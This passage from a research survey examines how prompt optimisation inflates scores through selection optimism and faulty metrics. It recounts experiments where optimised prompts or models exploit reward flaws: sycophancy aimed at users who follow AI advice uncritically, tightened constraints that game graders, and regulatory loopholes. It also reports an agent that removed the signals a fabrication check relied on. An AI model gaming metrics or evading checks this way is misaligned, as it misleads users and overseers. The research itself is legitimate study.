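GEPA's validation scores had the same problem. With 16 validation items, the gain on TREC, a question-classification task, was 38.8 points in validation but 19.2 on held-out data. On Banking77, where the task is to sort messages from bank customers, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. On GSM8K, the validation score rose by 6.2 points while the held-out score fell by 0.9. With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. These figures concern the scores GEPA uses to choose prompts, so they do not cast doubt on the gains its developers reported on separate test sets.

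The larger validation set gave better estimates but did not always lead to better prompts. GEPA's held-out gains were no larger with it, possibly because the smaller set left enough of the budget for about ten times as many rewrites. MIPROv2, which tested much the same instructions with both sets, gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16.

Hu and Tang's formula predicts these results only roughly. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. The formula assumes a fresh validation set, but GEPA reuses the same one throughout a run.

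Scoring prompts on a small set of tasks that the optimisation did not use removes the average bias. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last prompts on 64 new items cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many of the gains developers hope to measure.

Researchers can also report how well the rule for selecting prompts performs, instead of evaluating only the winning prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called SIREN, which freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. It uses one part to set the weight on each prompt and the other to measure performance. In the paper's experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. SIREN's confidence intervals treat the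 shortlist as fixed, so they do not account for the chance that a second search would produce different prompts.

General theorems about prompts address sampling error too. For *K* prompts fixed in advance and *N* independent tasks, a standard inequality puts every score within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its long-run value with probability 1 − *δ*. For 20 prompts, 500 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin is about 8 points. An optimiser can write any string, however, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. Covering every 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with the same margin would take about 80,000 tasks.

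*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) derives a tighter guarantee by weighting prompts by their probability under a language model, which favours prompts that read like ordinary text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of tasks must grow roughly in proportion to prompt length for a prompt's results to carry over to new tasks. Limiting prompt length therefore helps control sampling error. None of these guarantees covers errors in the metric itself. If the metric gives full marks for wrong citations, they imply only that it will do so at a similar rate on new tasks.

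### When the metric itself is wrong

Much of the work on metric error comes from research on reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's outputs against the smaller models. The large model's scores for these outputs rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

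If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. A decline in quality therefore requires some other kind of error, such as a type of bad output that the metric consistently overrates.

More data can reduce metric error if developers use it to improve the metric. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much a reward model can help when it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. Even if optimisation can change the outputs without limit, the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by roughly 40%.

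Maximising a faulty metric doesn't always lower true quality. If the metric overstates every output's quality by 0.1, it still ranks the outputs correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

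### A bound on the change in the gap

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies similar ideas to prompt optimisation, training and best-of-*n* sampling. It is a single-author preprint with no new language-model experiments, but readers can check its mathematics.

Wahi defines the gap for prompt *p* as $g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p)$, which is the metric error from the start of this section. He then limits how far the gap can move from its value under the starting prompt *p*₀:

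$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

*M* is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest errors on single outputs. If exact match gives 1 to a worthless guess and 0 to a perfect answer in different wording, its errors run from −1 to +1, so *M* = 2. A metric that scores every output 0.1 too high has *M* = 0, because an optimiser can't exploit a constant error.

*d* measures how much the new prompt changes the system's outputs. Writing $\pi_p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of output *y* on task *x* under prompt *p*, it is

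$$d = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_p(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_p(y \mid x)}{\pi_{p_0}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over tasks. If a system answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the new prompt makes it answer "yes" 90% of the time, *d* is about 0.37.

The proof has two steps. Changing the prompt moves a share *v* of the probability from one set of outputs to another. This changes the average error by at most *Mv*, which happens when all of that share moves from the most underrated outputs to the most overrated. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, *v* is at most √(*d*/2).

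For *M* = 2 and *d* = 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.2. Once *d* reaches 2, the bound equals *M* and gives no new information, since the average error can never change by more than its full range. Long outputs can easily reach *d* = 2 because the divergence adds up over tokens. A 200-token answer reaches it with an average divergence of 0.01 per token.

The bound is also a weak guarantee of real improvement. By the same argument, a 0-to-1 score can rise by at most √(*d*/2), so the bound can prove that quality rose only if *M* is below 1. A metric that gives full marks to both a perfect answer and a worthless one has an *M* of at least 1. But if *M* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.08, the gap can change by at most 0.04, so a score increase of 0.10 would mean that quality rose by at least 0.06.

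Limiting prompt length does not limit *d*. Suppose the starting prompt leads the system to answer "unknown" 1% of the time. Adding the six words "Answer 'unknown' to every question below" could raise that to 100%, which gives *d* = ln 100, or about 4.6. A page of advice the model already follows might barely change *d*. Best-of-*n* is easier to control, because its divergence from the original model is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 samples.

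The same amount of prompt editing can also affect outputs more on one task than another. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) compared pairs of outputs from the same, similar and unrelated prompts. How the prompts were related explained 42.9% of the variation in output similarity on GSM8K but only 1.7% on MMLU. That similarity measure is not *d*, but the gap between the two tasks suggests that developers would have to measure *d* separately for each task.

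### Why a smaller change can be worse

The bound limits how much the gap can change, so a larger bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap. Wahi shows this with three worthless outputs. The metric correctly scores the first and third as 0 but wrongly scores the second as 1. The starting prompt produces each output with probability 1/3, so its gap is 1/3. One family of prompts contains the starting prompt and prompt A, and another contains the starting prompt and prompt B.

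| Prompt | Probabilities of the three outputs | *d* | Gap | Largest change the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| A | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.374 |
| B | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 | 0.082 |

Prompt A changes the outputs much more than Prompt B does, but it moves probability away from the overrated output, so the largest gap in its family is the starting prompt's 0.333. Prompt B moves a little probability towards that output, which raises the gap to 0.400. The family that stays closer to the starting prompt therefore has the larger maximum gap. True quality is zero throughout, so this example shows a growing gap but not a decline in quality.

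Wahi does find one condition that settles such comparisons. If one family contains every prompt in another, its worst possible gap is at least as large as the other's. So letting an optimiser edit more text can't lower the worst case, although a given search may never find the prompt that produces it.

### A score that rises while quality falls

Wahi's second example has five possible outputs and two faulty metrics. One overrates rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common output.

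| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score, rare outputs overrated | Score, common output overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest method to follow. To find the chance that it returns a particular output, add up the starting probabilities of all outputs that score no higher, raise the total to the power *n*, and subtract the same quantity for outputs that score strictly lower. Applied to the table, this gives the following averages:

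| Samples (*n*) | Rare outputs overrated: score | True quality | Common output overrated: score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the first metric, sampling helps at first because it replaces output a with b and c. Later it finds d and e, and quality collapses. A developer who checked this metric on ordinary outputs would find an average score of 0.30 and an average quality of 0.31, so the metric would seem very accurate. The badly overrated outputs make up only 4% of the starting mix, so they hardly affect the average until the search selects for them.

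With the second metric, quality falls from the first step. The system already produces the overrated output half the time, so even choosing the higher-scoring of two samples lowers quality.

Wahi also models prompt optimisation as a single setting that can shift probability towards the rare outputs or towards output a, up to a fixed limit. When the metric overrates rare outputs, the limit helps by preventing the method from concentrating on e, and true quality ends at 0.60. The limit gives little protection when the metric overrates the common output. In that case, the score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality drops from 0.31 to 0.04.

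### Untested assumptions

The five-output example shows that these patterns can occur, but not how often. Wahi chose its probabilities and scores, and he does not claim that real prompts behave like a single adjustable setting. Real systems produce long outputs, and a prompt can change many of their features at once. Whether an optimiser finds a particular fault also depends on its search method, which needs to be studied in experiments with exploitable scores.

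The bound assumes only that the errors fall within a limited range, but using it requires numbers that developers rarely have. Estimating *M* requires knowing the true quality of the outputs that are scored least accurately, including kinds that the system has not yet produced. Estimating *d* requires output probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide. *Compared to What?* (2026) calculates a similar divergence from a model's probabilities for a fixed list of answer options. The calculation is harder for free-form answers because it has to cover whole sequences of tokens. Wahi doesn't estimate *M* or *d* for a real optimised prompt.

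He also considers a more general bound, in which the possible gap grows with *d* along a known curve. Applying this bound to a particular metric requires measuring the curve first. The analysis also assumes that the system's tools and permissions stay fixed. If an edit gives an agent access to a file of reference answers, the agent faces a different task, and comparing output distributions no longer describes the main change.

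### New tasks and independent evaluators

Wahi distinguishes new test inputs from independent evaluators, because each can reveal a different problem.

| | Same metric | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks used in the search** | Can reveal neither problem | Can reveal outputs that exploit the metric |
| **New tasks** | Can reveal memorised answers and lucky winners | Can reveal both problems |

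In the Harrow Bridge example, scoring exact match on new questions would show whether a prompt had memorised "37 years", but not whether the citations and arithmetic were sound. Someone checking the citations and arithmetic on the original questions would find errors in them, but might miss the memorised answer.

An evaluator is useful here only if its errors differ from the metric's. Several LLM judges can share a preference, such as for long answers or familiar phrases, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), responds to such faults in production by letting fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge. These checks work only for the requirements they test, so a file in a valid format can still have the wrong contents.

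The second evaluator can also lose its independence. If a developer keeps revising a prompt until that evaluator approves it, the evaluator has become part of the selection process. Its approval is then subject to selection optimism, and the surviving prompts are more likely to exploit its faults. Wahi therefore recommends a final set of tasks that has influenced neither the edits nor the decision to stop.

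## Experiments with scores that can be exploited

Formal analysis can show that a score may rise while quality falls, but not whether a real optimiser will find the flaw in the metric that allows this. Researchers can test this by optimising prompts against a metric whose flaws they know or can detect, then examining the resulting prompts.

### Rewards that pay for bad behaviour

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (revised June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and reinforcement learning (RL) in three settings where they had deliberately made the reward favour something a developer would not want.

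| Setting | Task | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, half of them with a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replying to simulated users who raise false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users whose history shows that they follow AI advice uncritically |
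| Word Chain | Building chains such as ROCK → ROLL → DICE, then criticising each link | Claiming that every link is sound, because the LLM grader reads the criticism and may reject a link that it faults |

GEPA found the exploits, and in all three settings, most of its prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with RL-trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates. The RL-trained models mentioned the exploit less consistently in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

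One sycophancy prompt explicitly tells the model to search the user's history for signs of scepticism, such as consulting doctors or lawyers, and to dismiss a sceptic's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction. If the user tends to act on advice without review, the prompt tells the model to confirm the suspicion as objectively true. RL-trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe the delusion, but very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

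This comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing. It is therefore not surprising that the chain of thought doesn't mention the exploit. They note that cheating on coding tasks usually takes planning, which makes it easier to spot in the reasoning.

GEPA also exploited the rewards less successfully than RL did. In two of the three settings, none of its prompts scored as high as RL, so RL may have learned tricks that none of the prompts described. Showing GEPA some responses from an RL-trained model narrowed the gap, even when the responses didn't include the model's reasoning. Developers could use this method to get a partial written account of what an RL-trained model has learned.

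### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

Prompts are easier to edit than weights. Biddulph and Carroll had an LLM "sanitise" the optimised prompts by deleting the lines that described the exploit. The reward that GEPA had maximised generally fell, exploitation became less frequent, and a separate score for the intended behaviour rose. This is what one would expect if the prompts combined an exploit with useful advice. In the sycophancy example, the LLM removed the part that sorted users by trust but kept the instructions to state that there is no scientific evidence, explain the psychology, and suggest therapy.

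A sanitised prompt scores lower on the faulty metric, so GEPA would probably put the exploit back if a developer resumed the search with the same metric. The lasting remedy is to repair the metric, and the unsanitised prompt can help with that. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that a developer would learn from the Hinted MMLU prompts to remove stray hints from the data, and from the Word Chain prompts to hide the model's commentary from the grader.

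Sanitising sometimes reduced exploitation without stopping it, because some of the remaining text still caused it. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. In one version of the hinted questions, where the hint was a fake grading script, the model copied the script's answer more often when the prompt described the model as a "logic engine" built to work with such a script. Worked examples of the exploit had a similar effect.

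*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of RL training, separated the prompt's effect more cleanly. Two Qwen models trained with a loophole instruction in the prompt exploited the loophole in nearly all their responses during training, but almost never once the researchers removed the instruction for testing. The researchers knew exactly what to delete because they had written the instruction, whereas an optimised prompt can spread the same influence over several lines.

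### Limits stricter than the request

The *PrefPO* experiments (March 2026) had no planted exploit, but the optimisers' edits were easy to compare with the original requests. PrefPO has an LLM compare the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, then rewrites the losing prompt. The paper tests the method on 148 requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. These requests had constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. The request itself was the prompt, so the optimiser could change what the user had asked for.

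The developers define prompt hacking as gaming the evaluation criteria instead of genuinely satisfying them, and they give two kinds of example. In the first, the new prompt sets a stricter numerical limit than the request did. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and another prompt capped a response at 200 words when the limit was 300. In the second, the new prompt bans words or phrases that were not in the request.

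An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, looked for such changes:

| Prompts | Flagged as hacked | Requests that passed all 20 runs | Average length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO-Minimal, told to change as little as possible | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

Many of these edits are a mild form of metric exploitation. A response of exactly 65 sentences satisfies a request for at least 50, and the stricter number leaves a margin for miscounting. But the model can no longer write 52 sentences when 52 would be best. PrefPO argues that such restrictions lower the quality of responses, but the pass rate doesn't measure this.

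The judge's labels are weakly validated. GPT-4.1 classified each prompt three times, and the majority label counted. All three votes agreed for 83% to 91% of the prompts, depending on the method, so the judge is consistent, but it could make the same mistake three times. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had touched, and the developers advise caution about the absolute rates. They did not have people check the hacking labels. Their 16 human raters scored other qualities of the prompts, such as readability, and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement).

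The gap between 86% and 37% is too large to come from random variation in the judge's votes, but its cause is uncertain. The developers suggest that an LLM chooses the better of two outputs more reliably than it gives each an absolute score, and that this may lead to more cautious edits. Length is another possible cause. TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, so they had more room for extra restrictions and gave the judge more text in which to find something suspicious.

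### Tuning to a lenient or a strict judge

LLM judges have flaws that are harder to list in advance. Scoring the optimised prompt's outputs with a different judge can reveal some of them, because a prompt that improved only by exploiting the first judge's biases should lose its advantage.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tried this on open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. They used a version of ProTeGi that criticised the answers which had scored worse than under the original prompt. One set of prompts received scores and feedback from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and the other from a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the results on 2,541 test questions. These are the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100:

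| Task model | Tuned to lenient judge: lenient score | Tuned to lenient judge: strict score | Tuned to strict judge: lenient score | Tuned to strict judge: strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +7.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.9 | +3.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +12.1 | +5.8 | +6.0 |

Every prompt tuned to one judge also worked to some extent with the other. The prompts tuned to the lenient judge scored higher overall than those tuned to the strict judge. Even under the strict judge, they scored clearly higher with two of the four task models and about the same with the other two. Under the lenient judge, they scored higher with all four.

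Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge mostly criticised things that an answer should have left out, and the optimiser turned these complaints into narrow prohibitions and case-specific rules. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general structures such as issue, legal basis, analysis and conclusion. The explanation fits the prompts, but the study covers only one pair of judges and one random seed for the optimisation, so the pattern might not hold with other judges or in a second run.

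Transfer between the two judges makes it unlikely that a quirk of one judge explains the whole gain, but a preference shared by both still could. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were also longer, and the judges did not penalise the extra length. These ten were the biggest successes, so they are weak evidence about a typical answer. Lawyers marking a random sample, without knowing which prompt had produced each answer, would give better evidence of whether the legal work had improved.

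### Selecting with several judges

If one judge has a weakness, a developer can use several. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines their scores and whether they share the weakness. In this invented example, three judges score a sound answer and two answers padded with impressive phrases:

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
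| Padding that appeals to judge 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| Padding that appeals to all three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.8 |

Averaging the three judges' scores ranks both padded answers above the sound one. Using the lowest score instead ranks the answer whose padding appeals mainly to judge 1 below the sound one, but not the answer whose padding all three judges like.

Adding judges can make optimisation less effective without making it safer. Elganayni and colleagues also tuned one task model, Qwen3-32B, to the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o and the two judges already described. The combined score rose by only 0.8 points. The new prompt gained 1.0 point under the lenient judge and lost 0.8 under the strict judge, while the prompt tuned only to the lenient judge had gained 4.2 and 3.5. Elganayni and colleagues attribute the poor result to conflicting feedback, since the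 judges penalised opposite errors.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, avoid conflicting advice by using their judges only to select prompts. Their method, GMPO, first estimates which parts of a prompt matter most, then has another model propose revisions. Its three "judges" do not grade responses. Each calculates a loss, which is lower when the prompt makes the reference answer more probable, much like APE's log-probability score. With $L_m(p)$ for the loss that judge *m* assigns to prompt *p*, GMPO selects the prompt with the lowest value of

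$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{L_m(p)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here *μₘ* and *σₘ* are the mean and standard deviation of that judge's losses over the current candidates. Dividing by *σₘ* stops a judge whose losses vary widely from dominating the choice.

GMPO averaged 84.2% on maths and reasoning tasks, compared with 83.0% for PMPO, an earlier loss-based method, and 80.0% for TextGrad. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a reference model. PMPO had the higher raw win rate (51.5% to 48.6%), but GMPO had the higher win rate after a correction for length (45.6% to 42.6%). GPT-4 Turbo was not used to select the prompts, so this is some evidence that GMPO's gains depend less on long answers than PMPO's do.

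These results do not show that using several judges prevents exploitation. None of the benchmarks has a planted scoring flaw. The comparison with PMPO changes the editing method as well as the judges, and one of the three judges, Qwen2.5-14B, is also the model doing the tasks. All three judges use the same reference answers, so an error in a reference would affect all their scores. Wahi recommends testing whether an exploit that works on one judge in a panel also works on the others.

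### Loopholes in written rules

Prompt-based search sometimes exploits a score at least as much as RL does. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulations. The 32 "historical" ones are real rules whose loopholes regulators or companies later closed, with those amendments removed. The other 40 are invented rules with planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds. The model sees the rules and the scoring rubric and writes a plan to score well, without being asked to look for a loophole.

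All the methods had the same rollout budget. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each one found:

| Method | Historical | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting, with a list of closed loopholes | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates text | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| RL | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

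RL led on the historical rules but not on the planted loopholes. Its training data mattered a lot, since RL trained on the historical rules beat RL trained directly on either planted set by more than 15 points. EvoPrompt's plans were also less realistic than RL's on the historical rules, with average feasibility ratings of 1.9 and 2.8 out of 4, respectively. As in the formal analysis, the type of optimiser alone does not determine how much it will exploit a score.

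The judge behind these figures is better validated than the one in the PrefPO study. When deciding whether a plan used the same loophole as a known amendment, it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs from the historical set. The economic outcomes are still simulated, so the results cover the search for loopholes but not the damage the plans would do.

Whenever a model found a loophole, SocioHack added a rule against it. In five historical environments that ran for 100 iterations, RL kept finding new ones. Many later plans reused an earlier mechanism but complied with the wording of the new rules. Prompt optimisers might do the same if a developer forbids each exploit by name but the metric still rewards it.

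### Whether a readable prompt exposes the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll argue that any strategy GEPA learns must appear in the prompt. This is true in the sense that GEPA changes only the text, but text can cause a behaviour without describing it, as the leftover jargon did.

Reading a prompt can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA on teams of agents that could obtain information through a designated query channel. Some optimised teams succeeded without relying on the channel because GEPA had written rules into their prompts for using visible features of the task to predict the information they needed. The rules also worked in new episodes, so they may count as a legitimate discovery. Someone reading the prompt still has to decide whether the developer would accept the shortcut.

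An optimised prompt reveals little about an exploit that the model already used with the starting prompt. In an early version of Word Chain, the starting prompt asked for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote none. This already avoided the penalty, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to leave criticism out. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the request for criticism before optimisation could reveal the incentive to omit it.

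Some faults are visible only to an expert. One legal prompt contains an instruction to apply a framework of "Ist-Zustand, Zieldefinition, Normkonzept" (current state, goal definition, norm concept). Elganayni and colleagues point out that this is not a framework for solving legal cases, although it sounds like German legal method. Another prompt gives "defamation under Art. 303 StGB" as an example, but that article of the Swiss Criminal Code covers false accusation. Defamation comes under Articles 173 and 174. Both prompts are easy to read and scored higher than the original.

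An exploit can also consist of advice that looks harmless line by line. One SocioHack plan for cheap air travel recommends taking only carry-on luggage and warns against linking a frequent-flyer account to unusual bookings. Together, these tips help a passenger buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leave at the stopover, which the airline's rules prohibit. When Liu, Mou and colleagues asked the model that had written such plans to review them, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. It was more reliable when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical language, and it often missed exploits that relied on ambiguous procedures. A different model or a human expert might catch more.

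A developer also can't tell from the final prompt which failures led to a given line or whether that line raised the score. Liu and colleagues, who developed VISTA, call GEPA's search path uninterpretable. Deleting a line and scoring the system again, on both the metric and an independent check, would show what the line contributes.

Structure search adds another difficulty because it edits code. In one reported case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, defeated a check for fabricated results by removing the signals the check relied on.

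Wahi argues that reviewing a prompt can't replace reviewing the outputs it produces. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this with three puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes. In some runs, models exploited the loopholes even though the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, and a reviewer who read only the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

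## Checks on whether answers rest on their evidence

Researchers have developed scores for checking cited answers against their sources. Most measure whether a source supports a claim, while fewer measure whether the system used the source to reach the claim.

### Citation precision and recall

The usual scores follow ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A claim with no citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations whose claim is fully supported and whose passage either supports the claim alone or adds support that the other cited passages lack.

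Here is an invented answer about the Harrow Bridge, with three claims and four citations. As before, document 1 gives the year it opened as 1931, and document 2 gives the year it closed as 1968.

| Claim | Cited documents | Do they support the claim? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1 and 2 | Yes, document 1 is enough | 1 of 2 |
| It closed 37 years later. | 1 and 2 | Yes, but only together | 2 of 2 |
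| No traffic has crossed it since. | None | No | – |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 3/4. Deleting the third claim would raise recall to 1, and dropping document 2 from the first claim would raise precision to 1. A prompt that makes the model write less can raise both scores, so a metric built on them also needs a check that the answer is right and complete.

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually takes an LLM judge. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) uses a simpler check that compares the titles of the cited documents with a benchmark's list of supporting documents. The answer above gets a perfect score on this check because it cites both relevant documents and no others. Another simple check, which measures overlap between quoted text and a reference span, also has failures in contract review.

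### Support and dependence

Precision and recall measure only whether a passage supports a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A reader can check this from the finished text. Faithful use of evidence also requires the answer to depend on the passage. Testing this means removing or altering the passage and running the system again to see whether the answer changes.

When a model can answer from its training data, it may write a sentence first and then cite a passage with similar wording, whether or not that passage influenced the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and estimate that up to 57% of citations in their tests were unfaithful.

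Asking the model where its answer came from may help, but nobody has shown how reliable the reply is. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models one-sentence documents such as "The capital of France is Tokyo". After the model had answered "Tokyo", they edited its cache, which stores the results of processing the earlier text, and then asked for the source. Deleting the document's part of the cache or replacing it with an irrelevant document's never changed the reply, but copying in the cached question and answer from a run with the same words and a different document changed it every time.

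The reply therefore relies on a trace left while the model was answering, not on a new comparison of the answer with the document. That trace might show only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the original reply matched the expected source, so the experiment can't show how often such replies are accurate.

### Removing or altering a source

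The most direct test of dependence deletes one document and runs the system again. Faizan and Alharthi score the effect of deleting document *r* as

$$\phi(r) = 0.8\,\Delta_a + 0.2\,\Delta_c$$

Here Δₐ is the share of distinct words in the two answers that appear in only one of them, and Δ_c is the same share for their citation lists. If the answers have six of their ten distinct words in common and the system drops one of its two citations, the score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42.

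In their worked example, a small Qwen model is asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its citations passed the title check, but deleting one cited document had little effect on the output, and deleting any of seven uncited ones changed it. The count of seven needs some caution because a document normally counts as influential if its score reaches the median for that question, so about half the documents will usually qualify. A change of wording also raises the score, even if the answer means the same.

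Deletion can also miss real dependence. If two documents contain the same fact, deleting either one may not change the answer. Deletion also requires many runs, about eleven for a question with ten documents. Faizan and Alharthi switched deletion off for their full set of 7,405 questions. On that set, the system averaged 71.6% on the citation score but answered 53.5% of the questions correctly.

Khan and Bhuyan alter a source instead of deleting it. In their Joker example, planting four words in the wrong passage moved the citation to that passage. The example comes from a larger test with five passages per question and one citation per sentence. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three datasets built from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one built from other web text.

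These rates are not directly comparable with the 57% from Wallat and colleagues, who tested a different model and counted only answers that repeated the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found that 60% to 74% of answers contained those words even when nobody had planted them, because the model had written them the first time. Their own rates have another possible explanation, because citing a passage that now contains the words could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check the flagged cases by hand.

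They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did 3.0 points worse on the web dataset. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven points. This suggests that rewarding right answers does little to make citations more faithful. However, the training changed the models' weights rather than their prompts, and the agents could not run their own searches in the test.

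### How often citations fail to support their claims

Support is easier to measure, and recent audits have found many failures. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents. Only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that did not exist, but an LLM judge found that 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The judge read only the title and abstract of each record, so it may have missed some support in the full text.

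Other results vary widely by system and benchmark. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three public search engines that write answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two other benchmarks for agents that write long research reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on one, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality on the other.

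These audits covered agents and commercial products and did not compare prompts before and after optimisation. They therefore show how much a metric that checks only the answer can miss, but not whether optimisation makes citations worse.

### Multi-hop questions that need only one document

Optimisers often train on multi-hop questions, which are meant to require a system to join facts from several documents. Many of these questions have shortcuts, so a right answer may not mean that the system used those documents.

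In *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a model was asked, without any documents, who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and it correctly answered "Mike Medavoy". When asked for the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace, the model took the correct answer, Hancock County, from a paragraph about the city of Greenfield. But it replied "Unanswerable" when asked where Dismore was born, so it had found the county without working out the birthplace.

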